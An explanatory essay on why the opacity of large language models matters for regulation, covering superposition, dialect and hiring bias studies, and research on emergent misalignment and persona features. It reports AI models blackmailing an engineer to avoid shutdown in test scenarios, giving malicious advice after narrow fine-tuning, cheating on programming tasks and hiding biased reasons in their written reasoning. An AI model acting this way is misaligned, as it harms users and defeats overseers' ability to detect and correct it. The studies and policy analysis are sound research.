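# Why the opacity of large language models is a governance problem, and how transparency could be tied to accountability and deployment

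## How a language model works, and the ways in which it is opaque

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network (in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers) to predict the next piece of text in documents that people wrote. They then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do many search engines, coding tools and office programs.

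Developers can measure what a language model does, such as how often it answers medical questions correctly or refuses to help with dangerous requests, but they often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where the company's interpretability researchers publish, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". This is usually called opacity. It has prompted a field of research that tries to explain models, and policymakers cite it as a reason to regulate what developers disclose, who is responsible for harm, and when a model may be deployed. How good a reason it is depends on what exactly someone cannot see and why.

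### What happens between the question and the answer

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds more than fifty thousand tokens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that the model has to represent each token with a list of at most a few thousand numbers. A list like this is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

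The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun it refers to. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each adds its result to it, so that, in the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, the list at layer ℓ is the original list plus everything the layers have added so far:

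h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

After the last layer, the program turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

The weights are the numbers that determine how the model processes text, and they stay the same for every user and every question. The activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, such as the running lists above. Together, the weights and activations make up the model's internals, as distinct from its input and output text. Someone who can see only the text has black-box access, while someone who can also examine the internals has white-box access.

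The weights start random. The training program presents a stretch of real text, has the network assign probabilities to the next token, and compares them with the token that actually follows. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 2 per cent. The program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have increased that probability, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next stretch. According to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023), the text amounts to hundreds of billions of tokens or even more than a trillion, and the number of weights is in the same range. Fine-tuning then continues the adjustment on smaller and more specialised material, often using people's preferences between two answers as the signal.

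Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". People choose the shape of the network, the training text, and the measure of error, but nobody decides what a given weight is for.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because every token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text serves as scratch paper. The chain of thought is output, like the answer, and the same internals produce both token by token. One would have to check whether it matches what those internals did.

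### Who is involved, and three words people mix up

The company that trains a model is its developer. A deployer puts the model to use, users type into it, and an affected person bears the consequences. When a bank rents a model to summarise loan applications, the bank is the deployer, the loan officer is the user, and the applicant is the affected person, who may never learn that a model was involved.

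After a model's creators fine-tune it, an application company may fine-tune it again on its own data, and users then steer it with instructions. Liao and Wortman Vaughan note that the application company can often reach the model only through an API, which lets it send and receive text. The bank therefore typically has black-box access, and the applicant has no access.

These people want to know different things, so no one document could serve all four. The developer wants to find faults and decide whether the model is ready to launch. The bank wants to know whether to use a language model for this job, the loan officer wants to know when to distrust a summary, and the applicant wants to know what can be done about a refusal.

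Three words for "making a model understandable" circulate as if they meant the same, and the confusion does real damage when someone drafts a rule. Interpretability is research that tries to understand a model from its internals. Explainability is the wider aim of giving people reasons for a model's outputs that they can understand and use, wherever those reasons come from. Transparency is the disclosure of information about a model or its maker to some recipient. (Liao and Wortman Vaughan concede that transparency has no agreed definition. Their own version concerns which information to disclose so that people can form an appropriate understanding, and they separate a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic one of how it works.)

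Transparency, interpretability and explanation can each occur without the others. A developer that publishes its test scores and data sources is transparent, but may have no idea why its model answers as it does. Researchers who score companies on disclosure are measuring what those companies publish. A developer whose scientists work out how the model does arithmetic, but keep the finding to themselves, has achieved interpretability without transparency. A bank that tells a rejected applicant which entry on the form would have needed to be different for approval has given a useful explanation without anyone examining the model's weights.

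### Opaque to whom, and about what

A model is opaque to a person when that person cannot find out how or why it produced an output. Opacity therefore depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Suppose the summary calls the applicant's employment history "patchy". The developer can look up which version of the model ran that day, but the applicant cannot. The bank can change one job date on the form, run the model again and see whether the word disappears. But it may be impossible for either the bank or the developer to find out why the model produced that word.

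Facchini and Termine describe a different, "received view" among researchers on explainable AI, which treats opacity as a property of the system itself, resulting from its complexity and from the fact that its numbers are not symbols with meanings. This view has some merit, but it is a poor starting point for policy because it leaves out nearly everything a rule could change: who has access, who has the training to use it, and how much time they get.

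A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), which draws on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, defines opacity as the responsible decision-maker's inability to survey the steps from input to output in time. Ignorance of those steps then becomes a trade-off between the value of the output and the resources needed to check it. By this definition, the same system can be opaque to a doctor with four minutes per patient and much less opaque to investigators with a year.

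The post also accepts a common reply to complaints about opaque machines, that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense. Opacity therefore cannot be the whole complaint against language models. Either something must also go wrong in the part nobody can see, or somebody must have a claim to know what is there.

### Three causes and two objects of ignorance

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, sorted the opacity of machine learning by its cause.

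One cause of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company or state agency could explain how its system works but chooses not to, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The remedy is disclosure or, where there is a good reason for secrecy, inspection by an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

Another source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. A person may have access to the code but be unable to read it. Education helps, as does an intermediary who can read the code for them, such as an expert witness or a specialist journalist.

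The remaining cause of opacity is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Full access to the model and technical expertise are not enough to overcome it. Training finds a combination of numbers that lowers the error, and nothing in the procedure favours combinations that correspond to steps a person would recognise. Possible responses are to research better methods of reading models, use a simpler model, or keep such systems away from decisions where the reasons matter.

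Secrecy should be distinguished from mismatch, because a company can use mismatch to justify secrecy. When asked to disclose its model, it may reply that nobody would understand the model anyway. But if people can't interpret the model's numbers, the company's own staff can't either, and outside auditors with the same access would start from roughly the same place. The difficulty of understanding a model is therefore a reason to let more people examine it.

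In 2022, the philosopher of science Florian Boge made a different distinction. People may not know how a network learned, meaning how training changed its numbers in response to the data, or they may not know what it learned, meaning which patterns in the data its outputs depend on. Boge argues that these are independent because researchers can work on either one without addressing the other, and he takes his evidence from particle physics. Physicists trained a network to pick out the traces of a hypothetical particle, then removed all information about one physical quantity at a time from the data. For one version of the particle, removing the mass was enough to ruin the network's performance. For another, the network still did somewhat better than chance until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. The physicists learned which quantities the network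 relied on without tracing how training had changed its numbers.

The same distinction applies to the loan summary. A developer that wants to stop the fault from recurring needs to know how the model came to associate certain histories with "patchy", while the applicant needs to know what the model responded to in this file. The physicists had a big advantage, though, because they could list their quantities in advance. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and there is a geometrical reason why one is hard to draw up.

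### More concepts than dimensions

A neuron in a language model, meaning one entry in a list of activations, usually does not stand for just one thing. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, a trait called polysemanticity. Brains show something similar. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow too.

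The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all active concepts, each scaled by the concept's strength. Multiplying the activation vector by one concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a reading of that concept. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, no concept affects the reading for another. But a space of four thousand dimensions has room for only four thousand such directions, just as a plane has room for only two, so the direction of any further concept must partly overlap with existing ones.

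The smallest case that shows the whole problem has three concepts in a plane. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory. Place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

a = (1, 0)  b = (−0.5, 0.866)  c = (−0.5, −0.866)

If only concept b is active, at full strength, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.866). The reading for a is then 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5, although it should be 0 because a is absent. The error is interference from b, and rearranging the arrows cannot eliminate such interference. For n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) (the Welch bound). For n = 3 and m = 2, this minimum is 0.5, which is the overlap in the 120-degree arrangement.

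A common network component, the ReLU, partly solves this problem by replacing every negative number with zero. The table shows the readings before and after that step.

| Active at full strength | Readings for a, b, c | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| b | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| a and b | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active, it can be recovered perfectly, even though three concepts share two dimensions. When two are active, the right pair shows up at half strength, and someone who looks only along a cannot distinguish "a and b, fully" from "a alone, at half strength". When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as when none are active. Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder can tell those two states apart, because the information is lost.

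Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three primaries can be used at once, every remaining colour has its own point, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

So the scheme works as long as few concepts are active together, which seems a fair assumption for text. A sentence about mortgage rates, for example, is rarely also about volcanoes and chess. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove versions of this for larger spaces. With d dimensions and well-spread directions, a ReLU readout can identify which concepts are active in every possible combination of up to roughly √d concepts. If the active concepts are chosen at random, it can identify nearly all combinations of a larger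 number, on the order of d divided by the logarithm of the total number of concepts.

In a model of realistic size, each overlap can be small. Fifty thousand directions in four thousand dimensions could in principle have overlaps of about 0.015, compared with 0.5 in the plane. But every active concept adds some interference. With overlaps of that size, about 66 active concepts whose interference had the same sign would together produce a full-strength reading for a concept that is not present.

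All of this assumed that the reader knows the directions a, b and c. In a trained model, the directions are not given and have to be found. Shi and colleagues treat finding the directions as a separate problem from reading values along known ones. A set of directions that reproduces the activations accurately is not necessarily the right one, since a different set may reproduce them too. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no word.

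Superposition is less certain in language models than popular accounts suggest. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it, including the triangles, but in very small networks, and called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Three years later, Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with prediction error falling as dimensions increase, roughly as the geometry predicts. For tokens, the case is close to arithmetic, since fifty thousand vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another in a few thousand dimensions. For abstract concepts in the middle layers, superposition remains an inference, and Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

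A neuron that responds to several concepts does not prove that the directions representing them overlap. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two concepts start on separate neurons, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and the concepts do not interfere with each other. Researchers also disagree about whether overlap is a defect. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use the angles between related concepts to encode how those concepts are related. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of concepts that people had rated.

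Even if these doubts are justified, language models would still be hard to read. If the overlaps carry meaning, a reader has to decode the relations between concepts as well as the concepts themselves. And a model whose directions didn't overlap at all would still combine them through billions of weights. But Barez and colleagues describe superposition as something that ordinary network designs permit, and they survey designs that restrict it, for instance by limiting how many neurons can be active at once. A model's opacity is therefore partly a result of how its developer chose to build it.

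### A published model and a secret scorecard

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A computer can read a hundred billion of these numbers quickly, but a weight on its own does not stand for anything. Boge contrasts this with the equation for a swinging spring, where one symbol stands for the friction and another for the frequency, so a physicist who swaps the spring knows which number to change. No one can say what a particular weight in a language model stands for, or whether the question makes sense.

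Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run experiments on its internals that are impossible with black-box access. It doesn't reveal the training text, which companies often keep secret, or explain to people affected by the model's output why the model wrote it.

Now suppose a lender decides on loans with a scorecard that it keeps in a drawer:

1. Two years or more in the same job: add 30 points.
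2. No missed payment in the last twelve months: add 25.
3. Debts below a third of yearly income: add 20.
4. Three or more new accounts in the last six months: subtract 15.
5. Approve at 50 points or above.

This system is completely opaque to a refused applicant, who gets a letter with the word "declined" in it and cannot find out more. If the lender showed her the five lines, she could understand the decision within a minute. She has the job and the low debts, but she missed a payment and opened three accounts, so her score is 30 + 20 − 15 = 35. She would have scored 60 if she hadn't missed the payment, or 50, which is just enough, if she hadn't opened the accounts.

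A rule requiring developers to publish how their systems work would solve the problem for an applicant assessed by a system that is understandable but secret, but it would do almost nothing for one whose file went through a language model. The two cases look alike to the applicant, though they have different causes and need different remedies. Many commercial language models have both problems. The developer keeps the weights secret, and could not interpret them for anyone even if it published them.

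The scorecard also shows why the definition has to include the question. Once the scorecard is public, she knows why she scored below 50, but not why a missed payment lowers a score by 25 points rather than 10. If the lender fitted those figures to its records of past defaults, the explanation is in those records, and she would have to ask for it separately.

### From opacity to rules

People who argue from the opacity of language models to the regulation of them rarely write the argument out in full. Written out, it has five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

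1. Language models are opaque. For some of their outputs, nobody can find out why the model produced them.
2. Some ethical failings, such as hidden bias and deception, lie in the part that nobody can see.
3. Some people have a claim to reasons for what a model does to them.
4. Research can supply reasons that are true, and not merely plausible.
5. Lawmakers should therefore tie disclosure to accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences, and to deployment, by setting conditions that developers and deployers must meet before they release a model or use it for a given purpose.

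The opening premise, that language models are opaque, holds for some questions and with present methods if "opaque" means the mismatch between a model's numbers and human reasoning. The rest of the argument must then use the word in the same sense. An argument that starts from numbers nobody can read and ends by requiring companies to publish documents has changed the meaning of "opaque" to "secret". The documents would reduce that secrecy, which is a different problem from the difficulty of understanding the numbers.

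The argument depends more on the claim about research than it seems to. If nobody can produce true reasons for the outputs that matter, language models will still have their failings and some people will still have a claim to reasons, but a different rule will follow. It might keep language models out of certain decisions altogether or, as some scholars propose, govern opacity instead of trying to remove it. And if most of the failings turn out to show in a model's behaviour, ordinary testing can catch them, and a good part of the case for examining the model's internals goes away.

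## Which ethical failings depend on what happens inside the model

The case for regulating opaque models assumes that some ethical failings are hidden inside the model. Surveys of the field cover a much wider range of failings. *Navigating LLM Ethics* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 192 papers under thirteen headings, including bias, privacy, misinformation and intellectual property, with environmental damage, manipulation of public opinion and lost jobs as smaller entries. It has no separate heading for deception by the model itself, which depends on the internals more than anything on the list. A fairly good way to sort these failings is to ask whether knowing the model's internal computation would change what people can detect, correct or trace to a cause.

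### Company records, outputs and internals

Some failings do not depend on what happens inside the model. The electricity used in a training run is recorded on the data centre's meter, and the wages of the people who label training text are in a contractor's accounts. A novelist who suspects that a developer copied her books needs the list of files it trained on and the licences it bought. If the model prints a page of her novel on request, she has some evidence from the output too, but if it doesn't, she still needs the list of files. Even someone who understood every weight in the model would have to ask the company for all of this. As with the lender's secret scorecard, the information already exists in a form people can read.

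Privacy leaks depend only partly on what happens inside the model. When a model prints a stranger's phone number, anyone can see the leak, and the developer can train the model to stop. But the number may still be recoverable from the weights and may reappear when a request is worded differently.

A false sentence can be misinformation or deception, depending on how it relates to the model's internals. Suppose a driver asks a model whether a bridge is open, and the output is yes when the bridge is closed. Looking at the bridge shows that the answer is false. It is a mistake if nothing in the model represented the bridge as closed, and closer to a lie if something did. Evidence from outside the model can also help tell which it is, for instance if the model gives the right answer whenever somebody else asks.

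Manipulation is similar. An experiment on readers can show whether a text changed their minds, but not whether the model fitted its arguments to a reader's weaknesses or produced arguments that happened to work.

The table gives a rough judgement of where knowledge of a model's internals would help. A "yes" means this knowledge would help if someone had it, whether or not present methods can supply it.

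| Failing | Detecting it | Correcting it | Tracing its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, labour conditions | No | No | No |
| Copyright | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Privacy leaks | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Misinformation | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Manipulation | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Bias | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for bias are the easiest to check because researchers have run large experiments on both the outputs and the internal workings of models.

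### Prejudice that appears only in dialect

Sociolinguists have long played people recordings in two dialects and asked what sort of person was speaking. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, did this to language models with text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into Standard American English. One pair starts "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and looked at the probability the model gave to words like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. The association between a word and the dialect is then the average, over all pairs, of

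log [ p(word | dialect version) / p(word | standard version) ]

A positive value means that the word is more probable after the dialect version. Nobody mentions race at any point.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In all five models, "rude" was among the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect. They also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of the dialect speakers and 62.1 per cent of the others. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases for dialect speakers and 22.8 per cent for the others.

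The most relevant comparison is between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained only the later model with human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked openly about Black people, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When they used dialect alone, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who checked the model by asking about race would have concluded that the training had worked. In *Covert Racism in AI*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Kalluri accused the companies of "playing whack-a-mole", improving only on problems that critics had already raised.

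Newer models have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three of them to rate paired tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models rated the dialect versions worse, and for most traits the gap grew when both versions appeared in the same request, as they might when an employer asks for a ranking of candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap was on average 52 per cent larger when the tweets appeared side by side. The growth was less consistent in some other versions of Llama, Meta's open model. In these side-by-side comparisons, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gap further.

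All of this evidence comes from outputs, though it took more output than an ordinary user gets. Hofmann and colleagues needed the probabilities of words the model might have written, and OpenAI restricted access to those for GPT-4. That obstacle is secrecy, and a rule giving researchers access could remove it.

The model's internals matter when someone tries to fix the fault. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) studies a milder bias in six open models. Given "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". To find where this bias arises, the researchers added random noise to the vectors for the dialect words, ran the model, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where restoration moved the model most towards the dialect. While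 the model was running, they added a "dialect direction" at those layers, which was the average difference between the activations for the two versions of a text.

This made the models match the user's dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning. Performance on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. Although the intervention reduced the bias more than the alternatives did, it did not remove it. The models still matched the dialect in only 50 to 66 per cent of cases.

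"Cause" can also refer to how the model was trained. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters that developers use to clean training text disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning, often give it lower scores as well. In Boge's terms, these facts concern how the model learned, while the layers and the direction concern what it learned. The facts about filters and scores are in the developer's files, so nobody has to decode the model's weights to find them.

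### Hiring, and the reasons models write down

A model that screens job applicants can write a paragraph of reasons for each decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether these reasons offer a way around opacity. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and added one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple set-up, the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points.

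Then the researchers added details that a real employer would include: the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps in these last three models vanished when they wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. To test whether the talk of diversity on Meta's page was the cause, the researchers deleted it, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

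Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and by having another model read it, and found none. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and again found nothing. Each decision came with a plausible reason about skills or experience. This doesn't settle whether written reasoning is faithful in general, but a compliance officer at this employer who read every explanation would have found no sign of the gap.

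They then edited the internals. From a set of short artificial texts about people of different races and genders, they computed the average activations for each group, and took the difference between two averages as a direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves its activation vector v along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the position of the midpoint along it. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and average (3, 1) for texts about White candidates and (1, 1) for texts about Black candidates. If we leave out a rescaling step, u is (1, 0) and b is 2. Résumés with activations (2.8, 5) and (1.2, 5) both become (2, 5). The second number, which might relate to years of experience, doesn't change.

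Karvonen and Marks tried this on four open models, and the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. They couldn't do the same for GPT-4o or Claude, because the edit requires access to a model's internals. The experiments also don't cover a whole hiring process, since they mostly lack detailed job descriptions and consider only two racial groups and two genders.

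One of their smaller experiments is the best argument for looking inside the model. They removed the names from the résumés and added a line about an alumni network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory. A racial gap appeared again. The outputs alone can't show whether the model was responding to race, the college's prestige, or some other difference between the two groups. But the same edit, using a direction computed from artificial texts unrelated to these colleges, removed most of the gap, which suggests the model was inferring race. Swapping colleges on a résumé could not have produced this evidence about the cause, though it isn't conclusive, because the direction may also capture other things that correlate with race in text.

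### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Developers know to test a hiring tool for racial bias, but it is harder to test for a failing that nobody has thought of. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) came across one such failing, which they first reported in 2025 and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

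On a selected set of such questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while none of the original model's were. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, another model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the training text had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. That model did not become malicious. The code was the same, so the difference must come from what the exchange implied about whoever was answering. In a further experiment, the training data consisted of number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, with the instructions left out. The sequences included numbers like 666 and 911, but a developer checking them would have found no harmful advice. Training on them still produced misalignment,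 most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

Betley and colleagues established all this from behaviour, and they could only guess at the mechanism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, went looking for it. They work at OpenAI and so had the weights of GPT-4o. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a very large dictionary. (The dictionary is one attempt to solve the problem that a trained model doesn't come with a list of its directions. This one had 2.1 million entries.)

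They put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the directions by how much their activity had increased. They added each of the top thousand in turn to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly brought out or suppressed the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is active on passages where morally dubious characters speak. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

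Their explanation is that a model trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would plausibly give it, and so to behave like them in other ways. This would also account for the control experiment, since a teacher who supplies insecure code on request is not acting maliciously.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related directions in four open models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by adding single directions to models that had previously behaved well. They then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the origin of these directions and found stories about villains and domination. Researchers can only do such a search if the training text is available, so here too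 explaining the internals depends on disclosure by the company.

The most useful finding for a regulator is that the toxic persona direction can become more active while a model still scores zero for misalignment on the main test. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. With health advice, misaligned answers appeared on the test once a quarter of the data was bad, and with code only at three quarters. The direction was already clearly more active at 5 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It also scored zero on the main test, but the direction was more active, and further tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

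This is the clearest case so far in which someone with access to the internals would have known something that someone with only the score would not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it was also an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably brought it out, and compared two models that differed only by a short round of fine-tuning. The model with 5 per cent bad data may already have been misbehaving in ways that the 44 test questions missed, or it may only have been closer to doing so. The repair did not require understanding the internals, since about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

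### Training on cases like the test

A model can also score zero because its developer trained for that result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to correct a fault that its own tests had found in its models. In these tests, the model works as an agent in a fictional company and has an opportunity to serve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing the engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities in 22 per cent of cases, averaged over three scenarios.

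The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to misbehave, and trained on those. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the transcripts so that the model also explained its ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered situations unlike those in the training data. Anthropic had trained its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. That model reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues call such training methods risky because "they reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without much reducing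 the misalignment itself.

Training data that looked nothing like the test worked better. In one dataset, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on this dataset matched the gains from the test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit.

A regulator might receive test scores for two new models that both show a blackmail rate of about zero. One developer trained its model on scenarios like those in the test, while the other taught its model something that carries over to new situations. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart from the scores. The first developer may not have meant to mislead anyone, since training on the cases where a model fails is an ordinary way to fix it. As a test becomes better known, a good score on it becomes weaker evidence of how a model will behave in new situations.

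The finding in *Teaching Claude Why* is mainly an argument for better behavioural tests. Kutasov and colleagues found the difference without looking inside the model, by running more tests on situations that the training had left out. A regulator could do the same by keeping some tests private, or by requiring developers to disclose which of their training data resembles the published tests. A developer can make that disclosure without understanding its model. Evidence from internals might add an independent check, as the toxic persona did, and it would be especially useful if a model could recognise a test and behave well only while being tested.

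### How far testing from outside can go

A serious objection to this whole line of thought is that researchers discovered nearly every failing described here without looking inside the model, often by comparing the outputs from matched pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. If such testing is enough, regulators should simply require more of it.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which automated the search. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might influence a decision. The system then writes two versions of each application, with and without the attribute, and compares the tested model's decisions on up to 2,500 of them. It discards any attribute that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. The remaining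 attributes influence decisions but are mostly left out of the written reasoning.

Without access to any model's weights, the system rediscovered the known effects of gender and race across seven models and three tasks. It also found effects of Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing, which earlier manual studies had not covered. In one loan experiment, a single sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of the model's responses mentioned religion. In one example, the same ratio of debt to income was described as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. A third of the biases the system reported had confidence intervals that include zero, so some may not be real.

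Outside testing can also track change over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 matched pairs of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

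A common objection is that such tests show that a failing exists, but not what causes it or whether a repair will hold in other settings. The objection is right about causes, but it doesn't prove that finding them requires looking inside the model. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in fine-tuning after 2023 reversed the gap, but their data cannot confirm it. Looking inside the models might help, but the developers' records of what they changed would also help and would probably be quicker.

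The point about repairs is stronger because there are examples. GPT-5.4-mini got its clean result in a set-up where it saw only the employer's name, the job title and the location, and answered with one word. Karvonen and Marks found that models with almost no gap in a simple set-up developed large gaps once a company description or a stricter standard was added. Kondapally and colleagues tried to repair a Llama model by training it to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same ratings. The gap shrank for six of the twelve traits, including laziness and incoherence, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but grew for eight, including those two, when it compared them side by side. Testing the model only on single tweets would have made the repair look partly successful.

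Testers can always add more situations, but they cannot try every combination of employer, instruction and job. A repair to the internals might cover untested cases if it acts on whatever produces the bias in all of them, and the experiment with the colleges is some evidence that this can happen. But Karvonen and Marks know that their edit carried over to new settings because they ran the matched pairs again there. The evidence that an internal repair works still comes from the model's behaviour, and the partial success with dialect shows that such repairs can fall well short.

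Proper tests of a model's outputs usually reveal bias, but they may not settle even whether a model is deceptive. The model's internals hold part of the cause of bias and perhaps a better remedy. A regulator who wants a lender to stop treating applicants differently by religion can act on a gap of 3.7 points without knowing what causes it. But the developer, who has to remove the gap and convince the regulator that it won't return with the next change to the application form, needs to know more about the cause.

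## Who is owed an explanation, and why

A developer whose model treats some applicants unfairly needs to know the cause so that it can fix the model. Many people think that whoever turned an applicant down also owes her an explanation, even though she has nothing to fix. The case for regulation relies on this moral claim, because forcing a company to explain itself is much easier to justify if somebody has a right to the explanation than if they would merely like one.

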